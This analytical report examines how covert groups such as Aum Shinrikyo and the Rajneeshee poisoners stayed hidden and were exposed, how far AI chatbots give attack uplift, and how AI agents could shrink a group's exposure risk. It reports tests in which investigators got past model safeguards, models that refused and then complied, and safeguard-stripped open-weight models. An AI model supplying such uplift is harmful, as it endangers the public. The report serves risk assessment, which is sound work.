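The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, built a commune of about 2,500 people in rural Oregon in the early 1980s. In 1984 they wanted to win control of the county government, but other voters greatly outnumbered them. Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, decided to make those voters too ill to vote. In September, teams from the commune contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the largest town in the area. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025, *The 1984 Rajneeshee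 Bioterrorism Attack*).

Only a few members knew of the plan. The nurse who ran the commune's medical corporation prepared the bacteria in a shed without most of her staff knowing. The corporation had bought its supplies legally from an ordinary medical company, so the purchases alone were not a warning sign.

The outbreak had several odd features. The same strain turned up in all the restaurants, but in different foods. Takeaway customers did not get ill, and neither did guests at private banquets who ate the same food from the same kitchens. A county judge had also become dangerously ill in August after drinking water at the commune. A member of the county's land-use board, which was in dispute with the commune, co-owned one of the restaurants (Oxford University Press, 2009). In November, investigators nevertheless blamed poor food handling.

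Poor hygiene was a sensible first guess, because salmonella outbreaks are common and deliberate ones are extremely rare. But it didn't explain why the banquet guests stayed healthy, and the investigators seem to have settled on it because they had no better explanation. The CDC, the US public health agency, has since used the outbreak to train people to recognise signs of a deliberate act and report them to the police.

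Residents suspected the Rajneeshees from early on, according to George Washington University. So did James Weaver, an Oregon congressman who had studied biology. He said in the History News Network's *Has Any American City Ever Faced Biological Warfare?* that he was familiar with salmonella from college. In February 1985 he set out the case in Congress, citing the commune's laboratory facilities, its hostility to the county and the earlier illness of visiting officials. Critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. He was right, but many people in Oregon already disliked the commune, so it must have been hard to tell whether a suspicion was based on evidence or dislike.

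A quarrel inside the commune exposed the poisoning after about a year. According to Bionity, a science website, the guru held a press conference in 1985 and accused several followers of the poisoning. Investigators then searched the commune and found salmonella identical to the outbreak strain, and several members confessed.

### A church's spies and a lodge's membership list

Operation Snow White was an unarmed campaign in the 1970s to find and remove unfavourable records about the Church of Scientology from government files. The Guardian's Office, the church department that dealt with opponents, ran the campaign. Its members took clerical jobs at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Justice Department and copied large numbers of documents. They also bugged a meeting of IRS officials. The record is unusually complete because the defendants later accepted a long written statement of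 the evidence in court.

The spies looked like ordinary employees, and they worked for well over a year before anyone stopped them. In June 1976 a night librarian at the federal courthouse in Washington became suspicious of two men and alerted the authorities. FBI agents questioned the men, who showed forged IRS passes, and let them go. Investigators soon traced and arrested one of them, Gerald Wolfe. The other, Michael Meisner, had supervised much of the spying. The church hid him for about a year and later put him under guard, but he escaped and went to the FBI. In July 1977 agents raided the church's offices in Washington and Los Angeles. Eleven people were eventually convicted, including Mary Sue Hubbard, the wife of the church's founder.

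Italy's P2 (Propaganda Due) lodge was better protected. Licio Gelli, a businessman, ran it through the 1970s. Many Italians had heard of the lodge, which Gelli discussed in a newspaper interview in 1980, but they didn't know who belonged to it. In March 1981 magistrates investigating the banker Michele Sindona ordered a search of Gelli's premises near Arezzo. The police found a list of 962 names, among them ministers, generals, members of parliament and the heads of the intelligence services. The government fell within days of publishing the list.

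A parliamentary inquiry under Tina Anselmi judged the membership list to be genuine and treated P2 as a serious threat to democracy. An Italian court later acquitted leading members of conspiring against the state, and historians still disagree about how far the lodge was a plot and how far it was a network for exchanging favours. The most troubling names for detection are those of the intelligence chiefs, because they led the services that might have investigated the lodge.

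### What exposed each group

| Group | Who knew | Time hidden | Signs outsiders had | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About a dozen took part in attacks; others helped, often unknowingly | About six years from the first murder | Complaints, a missing family, foul smells, sarin residue | A kidnapping inquiry, the subway attack, then raids and confessions |
| Rajneeshee poisoners | A small number in a commune of about 2,500 | About a year | Sick officials, an odd outbreak, open hostility to the county | The guru's accusation after a split |
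| Operation Snow White | At least the eleven people convicted | About three years | Forged passes, strangers at a courthouse at night | A librarian's suspicion, then a defector |
| P2 | 962 people on the list, few of whom knew most of the others | About a decade | Rumours and press reports | A search in a banking inquiry |

Investigators found these groups while looking into a kidnapping or a bank, or because an insider talked. None were found by searching for secret groups. Outsiders had often suspected the right people long before, but they lacked the proof needed to get officials to act.

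The number of people who knew a secret is a poor guide to how long it lasted. P2 had by far the most members of these groups and stayed hidden the longest, which fits poorly with any simple formula in which each extra member adds the same risk of a leak. Its members had careers to protect, and most could have revealed little beyond their own membership. The Rajneeshee poisoners were few, but they were exposed after their leaders fell out.

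All four also had a larger organisation around them that supplied money, premises or respectable jobs. A handful of people without one would have left fewer signs, but would also have had far fewer resources.

### Whether Aum's failures are reassuring

In CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst at the think tank New America, cites Aum as a reason to doubt that terrorists can easily cause mass casualties. The sect had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed subway. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but its chemical weapons were crude. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, which the FBI attributed to one of America's leading biological weapons researchers.

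Bergen also describes the harm that exaggeration can do. After the September 11 attacks, American officials became so worried about terrorists with such weapons that their fear helped lead the country into war in Iraq, over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. An investigator who overestimates a small group may also do harm.

Aum may have failed partly because it was a cult, and not only because the science was difficult. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cult-like organisations may be the least suited to such work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere spoils scientific judgment. Danzig and colleagues similarly found that Aum gave power and money to people who were badly placed to judge the programmes. Both findings support Bergen's scepticism about sects, but they give less reason to expect a disciplined group to fail.

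Danzig had answered Bergen's argument years earlier by pointing out that Aum could keep trying after each failure. According to Fox News' *Study*, he made the comparison to Russian roulette at the launch of the CNAS study, saying that such groups are like a player who fires one empty chamber after another until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded". Before the subway attack, Aum had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven. If each of those seventeen attempts had a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would have been about 83%. The real attempts weren't independent, since Aum sometimes repeated its mistakes and sometimes learned from them, but trying repeatedly clearly made success much more likely.

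The death toll in Tokyo can also be a poor guide to the harm Aum could have done. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died if Aum had prepared and spread the gas better. That estimate looks high, because the sect never found an effective way to spread its weapons. Its doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, later told Danzig that it would have achieved mass production within a few years. He was well placed to know about the work, but he wasn't the sect's main chemist and nobody can check his forecast.

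Bergen and Danzig largely address different questions. A single plot by a group like Aum will probably fail, as Bergen says, but a group that nobody stops can try again. A failed attack is therefore valuable evidence if someone notices it, and Aum's went unrecognised. Bergen doubts that this record of failure will continue, because he expects AI and synthetic biology to make it easier for terrorists to create pathogens.

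### The groups nobody found

All of this evidence comes from groups that were eventually exposed. Suppose 100 covert groups had formed, and investigators found half of them within five years and never found the rest. A historian would know about only the 50 that were found, and might wrongly conclude that such groups are always exposed quickly.

The record is also skewed towards violence. Aum is famous because it attacked a subway. A sect that bought some chemicals, lost interest and disbanded would not be in the history books, and one that broke up after its leader went to prison for fraud probably wouldn't be either. Anyone judging from famous cases will therefore tend to overestimate how often such groups carry out an attack, while also underestimating how long a group can stay hidden.

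These cases also don't show how reliable any particular sign is. Angry parents complained about Aum, but parents complain about many religious groups that never hurt anyone. Judging that sign would require counting the harmless groups that drew the same complaints, and histories of terrorism rarely include them. The Aum badge in Sakamoto's home was stronger evidence, because an innocent group's badge would rarely turn up in the home of a family that had disappeared.

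The known cases offer some evidence about what can stay hidden, because each group did things that nobody recognised at the time. If Aum had given up after the truck attacks of 1990, those attacks would probably still be unknown, since there were no victims. If Sheela and the guru had stayed on good terms, the outbreak in The Dalles might still be on record as a case of poor food handling. Police and public health files may well contain similar episodes recorded under ordinary explanations, though nobody can say how many.

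Defectors helped to expose Operation Snow White, and a falling-out helped to expose the Rajneeshee poisoners, so human sources look very effective. But known cases overstate how often members betray secret groups, because a group whose members all stay loyal is less likely to be discovered.

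## Estimating what a small group can do with AI

A group as small as Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle could now ask an AI model for some of the knowledge that Aum lacked. How much difference this makes depends on what models will provide, what groups manage to do with it, and what obstacles to causing harm remain even with good advice. These questions need different evidence, because a workable plan from a chatbot doesn't show that anyone could carry it out, and an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have done just as well without one.

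### What models will provide

In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their makers. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electricity grid meant to damage the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced workable information in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert commanded a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

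In every test, the safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past them. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports how one company classified the replies to more than 300 of the prompts. It counted a third as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. This leaves almost no room for harmful answers, so either the company classified some replies too favourably or the investigators needed only a few harmful ones to succeed.

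The investigators ran the test only once on each chatbot, so it can't show how often a chatbot would fail. They also didn't disclose which chatbot gave which result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the comparison between models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it in hours when it might otherwise have taken weeks or months. That saving is an estimate, because nobody did the same task without AI for comparison.

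Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tested many more models with much less effort on each. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presents the first results, from July. The testers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, in English and without follow-up questions. Of these models, 23 were open-weight and four closed, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's longer account of the work. The graders looked for "uplift", meaning help beyond what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. To measure it, they had an AI agent run the equivalent web searches and compared the results with the model's answer.

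About a third of the responses gave usable uplift. Models fully refused 57% of the requests, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining responses must have given some. In 15% of all responses, the model first refused and then supplied the content. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information.

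Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with agents and autonomous operations. A covert group might value this second kind of help more, because its few members have to organise everything while staying hidden.

By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five models had failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it fully answered even one question about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall. This standard is very strict. If the test had included 300 mass-casualty questions, a model that fully answered only one in 200 on average would still have had a 1 − 0.995^300 chance of failing, or about 78%. So the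 result doesn't mean that three in five models usually help terrorists, but the strict standard suits the problem because a persistent group may need only one good answer.

Other testers have had similar results. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test of ten popular chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, working with CNN. Researchers posed as users interested in violence, and most of the chatbots would help them.

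Refusals may hardly matter for a group that downloads its model. People can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and every stripped model in the October test failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 with its original safeguards and about 3 without them. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had more than 29,000 repositories advertised as uncensored or unprotected versions.

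Removing a model's safeguards makes it more likely to help, but doesn't add to its knowledge and can make it perform worse. *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its safeguards, which determine how much of that help users receive. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Ergo. If a group has its own servers, an assessor should therefore assume that the model will answer, and estimate how good the answers would be from the best model the group could run.

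### What groups have done with AI

*"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, covers cases in which AI helped with the practical side of an attack rather than with propaganda. It counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. In late August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack. They alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", a phrase that doesn't specify what the AI contributed.

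Tech Against Terrorism keeps a broader list, which includes mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism. By July 2026 it had more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. A death counts as linked if an AI tool assisted in the plot or attack in which the person died, whether or not they would have died without the tool's involvement.

Several of the best-known cases involve people acting alone. The attacker in a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025 had planned it with a chatbot over several months, and gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A stabbing or a shooting requires little expertise, so the AI probably gave little technical help and may have mattered more as companionship. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a long exchange can correct a would-be attacker's mistakes, settle their doubts and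 make them feel that somebody takes the plan seriously. That could well affect whether a lonely teenager goes ahead, but it seems less important for a group whose members already encourage one another.

The clearest case of an organised cell using AI is the bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on the charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026 and adds that the main accused had reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket.

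This is good evidence that an organised cell asked a chatbot for technical help, but weak evidence that the help mattered. A court has yet to test the charge sheet's accusations. The accused had also used YouTube, and the explosion at the Red Fort came from a car, so the chatbot's advice about rockets may not have contributed to it.

There is stronger evidence that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, uses AI regularly. Researchers at Cambridge University interviewed its militants, who said they used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and to improve their tactics. The researchers also found that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. The militants may have exaggerated, but their accounts suggest that organised groups have moved past occasional experiments. Boko Haram also has years of practice in making bombs, so a new group that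 asked the same questions would be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

Other attempts have failed or had no publicly known result. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, according to ABC News. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-Islamic State chat group who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism's October research found one extremist chatbot using the models it had tested, but no other sign that terrorist or extremist groups were using them.

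That absence is only mildly reassuring. A company can find a dangerous conversation on its own servers, and police can find one on a suspect's phone, but a careful group using a downloaded model leaves no record with any company. *Guardrails Under Test* also points out that arrests come months or years after the conduct that led to them. The known cases therefore mostly involve older models and careless users.

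The record can also overstate AI's contribution. As chatbots become as common as search engines, they will appear in more plots whether or not they help. To estimate how much AI contributed, an assessor has to compare the plot with what the same people could have done using a search engine and a video site. Among the cases above, only the Boko Haram interviews include direct testimony that AI made attacks more effective.

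### The dispute over what still stands in the way

CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to cause a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. It argues mainly that terrorists are conservative about methods. A new weapon that fails wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. Long experiments also make the group more likely to be discovered through informers or surveillance. A gun or a simple bomb usually works, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

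The brief's second argument is that a group with a good plan may still fail to carry it out. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. An advanced operation also needs money, practice and members who trust one another, none of which a chatbot can supply. In biology, models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but a group would still have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and learn the skills that come only from doing the work. AI will also help counterterrorism agencies, so a more capable group won't necessarily be more successful.

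Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, reads the same history differently, arguing that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive. Planning such an attack requires specialised knowledge, unlike wanting to commit one, so a tool that supplies the knowledge gives would-be attackers what they more often lack. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a letter asking GAO to study the subject, similarly warned that generative and agentic AI could fundamentally alter terrorism. The letter shows official concern, but it isn't evidence that the change has happened.

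Perhaps guns and bombs are so common because terrorists prefer them, in which case better advice about exotic weapons will change little. Or perhaps most groups use them because anything else has been too difficult, in which case the 80% reflects a barrier that AI may be lowering. The 80% figure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Groups probably differ in how willing they are to use a weapon that spreads. A movement that claims to fight for a population has reasons to avoid one that could spread through its own supporters, and CSIS notes that even Islamic State had such supporters. The CSIS brief makes an exception for cults and for people who want mass death or the collapse of society, some of whom the FBI now classes as "nihilistic violent extremists". CSIS's reassurance is weakest for these groups because they have no wider support to lose, so what limits them is much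 more their ability than their willingness.

*Guardrails Under Test* accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about cheap and dependable tools but draws the opposite conclusion. A stripped open-weight model on private hardware is cheap, easy to use and adaptable, and no company can monitor or withdraw it. It might therefore appeal strongly to terrorists who dislike novelty. This is a persuasive argument that groups will adopt AI, but they could use it to plan the same kinds of attack as before. The argument also applies better to small models than to the best ones, which need expensive servers. *Guardrails Under Test* also claims that a handful of people with a laptop can now contest organisations as large as states, but none of the terrorist cases described above comes close to that.

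Cyberattacks offer the best evidence that AI lowers skill barriers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attack succeeded against devices with weak passwords and no second login step, so AI may have increased its scale more than its sophistication. Still, attempting such an attack previously required more people or more training. By June, attackers were using several AI agents to test malicious software and report the results, work that would once have occupied a small team.

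Nearly all of a hacker's work takes place on a computer, unlike a bomb-maker's. An agent can try something, see the error and try again within minutes, without buying materials or producing smells that neighbours might notice. Those who expect agents to remove skill barriers have real evidence for this kind of work, which METR's time horizons also cover. For laboratory and workshop tasks, they mostly have tests of models' answers, and far less evidence of what inexperienced people then manage to do with them.

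Neither side has good evidence about patient, well-funded groups. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours for each plan, and Tech Against Terrorism's July test allowed one question at a time. A group with a few million dollars and two years could run agents for months, check their answers against one another, buy equipment and pay for training, so the chatbot tests probably underestimate how much it could learn. Most of the recorded attackers had little money and used ordinary weapons, so their modest results are very weak evidence of what such a group could achieve. CSIS's statistics have the same limitation, because a rare group that spends years on a single project hardly affects a count of attacks.

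Aum's failures show that wealth and patience don't guarantee success either. A good model might have filled some of the gaps in the group's knowledge. It could also have detected that the group's process was failing, but Aum's leaders would still have had to accept that finding.

### Money, skill, materials and time

An assessor can learn more by listing what a particular project requires than by asking whether AI makes groups more dangerous in general. Almost any project needs money, skill, materials and time, and AI reduces some parts of each requirement much more than others.

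| Requirement | What AI can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Wages for programmers, translators and researchers; the effort of raising money by online fraud | Premises, equipment, materials, computing costs |
| Skill | Book knowledge, software, troubleshooting | Hands-on practice, composure, trust between members |
| Materials | Little beyond research and paperwork | Obtaining, moving and storing them |
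| Time | Reading, planning, computer work | Deliveries, building, physical tests, winning people over |

The rule is to reduce only the parts of a project that AI can do, and then see which part takes longest. If a project would take time T without AI, a fraction f of it is work that AI can speed up, and AI makes that work s times as fast, the new duration is:

T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, and it assumes that the steps follow one another. A weapons project might take 24 months, with a quarter of the time spent on reading and planning and the rest on buying, building and testing. If AI makes the reading and planning ten times as fast, the project still takes 18.6 months. Even instant advice couldn't bring it below 18. A 24-month hacking campaign with 90% of the work on computers would shrink to about four and a half months if AI made that work ten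 times as fast.

The chance of success works differently, because the chances of completing each step multiply. Suppose the weapons group has a 20% chance of working out what to do, a 30% chance of then obtaining the materials, and a 10% chance of then making everything work in practice. Its overall chance of success is 0.6%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 2.4%. Sceptics and people raising the alarm would both be right, because the project would still very probably fail but the danger would have quadrupled. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that AI's contribution isn't necessarily small just because other barriers remain.

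The assessor starts with the group's aim and lists what the group would have to obtain or do to achieve it. For computer work, the safest assumption is that the group has the best model on public sale, or one three to seven months older if it has to run its own. For physical work, the assessor should assume that AI helps little until there is evidence that beginners with a model do better than beginners without one. A bid for political power depends on whether soldiers and officials obey, unless AI already does their jobs. The longest remaining step determines the earliest date by which the group could plausibly be ready.

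Assessors should check a group's money separately, because money can make up for other shortages. A group that lacks a chemist may hire one, and a group with its own legitimate business may already have a laboratory. When an obstacle seems likely to stop a group, the assessor should therefore ask how much it would cost to remove and whether the group has that much. CSIS expects AI to help terrorists raise money mainly through fraud, such as more convincing scams and fake charities, though it notes that terrorists tend to be worse at fraud than professional criminals.

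These estimates go out of date quickly. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the computer tasks that an agent can complete will get about ten times longer in a year, so an assessment from last winter could badly understate what a group can now do online. Deliveries and building work won't speed up nearly as fast. They are also harder to hide than a conversation with a model, because a supplier needs an address and someone has to be there to receive the goods.

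## Estimating how long a small group can keep its secret

An investigator who knows when a group could be ready still has to estimate the chance that somebody will expose it before then. In the past, more ambitious plans were usually more likely to be exposed because they needed more people, any of whom could talk, make a careless mistake, quarrel with the others or turn out to be a police spy. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that when many men keep a conspiracy secret for a long time, "it is held to be a miraculous thing", according to *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021). The need for many people has been the defender's greatest advantage because it makes exposure more likely even when nobody is looking for the group.

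### A formula for leaks

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that members mostly try to keep the secret, that a single leak is enough to end it, and that leaks happen independently of each other. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within t years is about:

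1 − exp(−pNt)

Grimes's exact formula has 1 − (1 − p)^N in place of pN, which makes almost no difference when pN is small.

To estimate p, Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed bad forensic science at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

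| Secret | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

We can check the PRISM figure with the approximate formula, which reaches 50% when pNt is 0.693. Thirty thousand people keeping a secret for six years makes 180,000 person-years, so p is 0.693 divided by 180,000, or about 3.9 in a million. The exact formula gives 4.09 in a million.

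Grimes used this lowest rate for his main results, to give the conspiracy theorists the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, 5,000 people have about an 18% chance of a leak over ten years, and ten people have a 0.04% chance. The highest of the three rates raises the figure for ten people to 2.4%.

By the same arithmetic, 125 people could keep a secret for a century with a 5% risk of exposure, and ten people would keep one for more than 24,000 years on average. Neither figure is credible. Grimes built the model to rule out plots that would need hundreds of thousands of people, and an assumption that is cautious for that purpose can be badly wrong for a group of ten.

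### Why the formula is unreliable for small groups

The main problem is how Grimes counted the people who knew each secret. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff, though he acknowledged that far fewer had probably known about the programme. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the size of an institution has little to do with how many of its employees could discover a particular secret. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person would be a hundred times higher, and a group of ten would have a 4% chance of a leak over ten years. Everyone in a group that small is likely to know the secret, so a rate based on the people who actually knew is the right one.

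Hagen also points out that three very different cases are a tiny sample, and that all three secrets came out, so the rates are probably too high for conspiracies in general. Grimes accepted this possibility but thought his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than made up for it.

The philosopher M Dentith noted in an earlier critique that none of the three people who revealed these secrets was a conspirator. Whitehurst hadn't taken part in the fraud he reported, and Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen, defending Grimes, replies that they were at least insiders at the institutions concerned. The three cases are therefore a better guide to a faction in a ministry or an AI company, where colleagues might notice something and object, than to an independent cell, which has no such colleagues.

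A leak doesn't always expose a secret. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them for years. Japanese police similarly ignored parents who complained about Aum Shinrikyo. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals.

The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as a suspicious librarian or a detective on another case. They can be roughly included by applying Grimes's method to past covert groups and counting exposure by any means. Operation Snow White, the Scientologists' spying campaign, lasted about three years and led to eleven convictions, which gives an exposure rate of about 2.4% per person per year. About a dozen Aum members carried out attacks and stayed hidden for about six years, which gives a rate of about 1%. At these rates, a group of ten would have roughly a 60% to 90% chance of exposure within ten years.

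These rates are rough too. More than eleven Scientologists may have known about the spying, and both groups committed crimes that left victims or witnesses. A group that worked only on computers might be harder to notice. The formula's answers range from 0.04% to 90%, which is too wide to predict how long a particular group will last. The formula is more useful for comparing plans, because the chance of exposure depends on the number of people multiplied by the time they need.

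A group needs to keep its secret only until it acts, which might mean six months rather than ten years. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so a plot that comes to light afterwards may still have succeeded.

### What secrecy costs a group

A group can lower its risk of betrayal by telling members less about what the others are doing, but then they work together less well. Georg Simmel, a German sociologist, began *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906) by observing that all human relationships depend on people knowing something about each other. A merchant can do business with a correspondent partly because he knows that the correspondent wants to buy at a low price and sell at a high one. Members of a secret group often lack this kind of knowledge, so they can't easily help each other or correct each other's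 mistakes.

*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) describes how terrorist leaders have to delegate attacks, fundraising and recruitment to people who often disagree with them. Recruits who are good at violence tend to want more of it than their leaders do, and members who live underground lose touch with politics outside. In 2005 the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq had to tell a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, because otherwise local people would "start fighting us in the streets".

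In Shapiro's simplest model, a leader knows the best target, θ, but an operative doesn't. The operative would rather attack θ − d, where d measures how far the two disagree. The leader can send a message about the target, but this makes the government more likely to identify the group and stop the attack. Without the message, the operative may attack the wrong target.

Keeping members under control creates further risks. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian terrorist group, made members report their travel expenses. Aum, al-Qaeda and Italy's Red Brigades also produced paperwork much like an ordinary office's, apart from its violent subject. Such records help a leader notice theft or disobedience, but investigators who find them can learn a great deal from them.

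Shapiro developed the argument in a book, *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, which draws on 108 memoirs by people from 40 groups. According to a review by Marone (2014), the book describes trade-offs between security and control over attacks, and between security and the efficient use of money. The Provisional IRA fits this theory poorly. Between 1976 and 1979 it reorganised its military operations into cells, created an internal security squad and trained members to withstand interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and says that such innovations seem fairly rare in terrorism. Marone asks what the term covers, and whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro believes.

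Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers modeled the problem mathematically in 2009. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains that such models multiply two scores. The secrecy score is the share of the network likely to stay hidden after a discovery, and the information score measures how easily members can reach each other. The best network has the highest product.

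Suppose police arrest one of ten members at random, and each of this person's contacts then has a 10% chance of discovery. If all ten members talk to each other, 81% of the network stays hidden on average. The information score is 1 because every message goes straight to its recipient, and multiplying the hidden share by this score gives 0.81. In a star-shaped network, where everyone talks only to the leader, 88% stays hidden, but most messages take two steps, which cuts the information score to 0.56 and the product to 0.49. If each contact's chance of discovery rises to 80%, the star does better, with a product of 0.42 against 0.18 for the fully connected network. Police pressure can therefore make a group less effective even when it leads to few arrests, because the group has to communicate less.

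No network design removes the problem completely. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) illustrates this with the Minotaur, which Daedalus hid in the Labyrinth but couldn't wall up because it had to receive a tribute of young Athenians every nine years. Similarly, a leader whom nobody can reach is safe from informers but can't lead.

These models are hard to test because researchers can't survey a secret network. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) notes that the data also depend on how various observers found and interpreted the links between members, and that the resulting biases have received little study. For example, a map of a terrorist network may partly reflect where the police looked.

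### When agents do the work of recruits

AI agents could weaken these trade-offs, and they may be an example of the new organisational technology that Marone asks about. An agent running on the group's own machines won't confide in relatives or quarrel over money, and an undercover officer can't take its place. The leader can give it full instructions without a meeting or a courier, which removes much of the risk of communication in Shapiro's model.

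AI lowers the risk of exposure by shrinking the group and shortening the time it has to hide. Suppose a hacking campaign would once have taken 20 people two years, or 40 person-years of secrecy. At an exposure rate of 1% per person per year, roughly the rate calculated for Aum, the group would have had a 33% chance of being exposed before it finished. If AI agents let four people do the same work in four and a half months, the total falls to 1.5 person-years and the chance to about 1.5%. The 1% rate is very uncertain, but the fall in person-years doesn't depend on it.

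As a group shrinks, the number of relationships that can go wrong falls faster than the number of people. Twenty people form 190 pairs, while four people form only six. This matters because quarrels helped to expose the Rajneeshee poisoners, who were also a small group.

A group that starts small benefits more than one that replaces existing members with agents, because dismissed members can still talk. Losing members also doesn't undo the risk the group has already taken. Grimes's original equations wrongly allowed the overall chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died or disappeared. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this, so that the chance can only rise with time.

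AI agents can't yet replace the people a group needs for laboratory work or a coup. They can also misunderstand instructions and make mistakes that attract attention.

Small groups are also easier to expose once someone talks. Anyone who leaves a group of four that works closely together can probably describe the whole plan, while an ordinary member of a large sect may know nothing about its crimes.

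### People who can still report a small group

Someone who works alone can still worry their family. Ted Kaczynski's brother recognised Ted's ideas and phrasing in the Unabomber's published manifesto and contacted the FBI. Relatives and friends can notice that someone has changed without knowing about a plan. Most changes that worry them will have innocent explanations, so the police need to ask what the family or friends saw or heard.

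Defectors know a lot about the group, but they often have crimes of their own to hide. Kazuaki Okazaki, who fled Aum after helping to kill the Sakamoto family, would have risked his own conviction by going to the police. Offering leniency could bring such people forward, but it could also attract people who make up or exaggerate information.

Undercover officers will find it harder to join groups that use AI agents, because those groups need fewer people. The groups still need premises, equipment and money, so an officer or informer may have a better chance of meeting them as a landlord or supplier than as a recruit.

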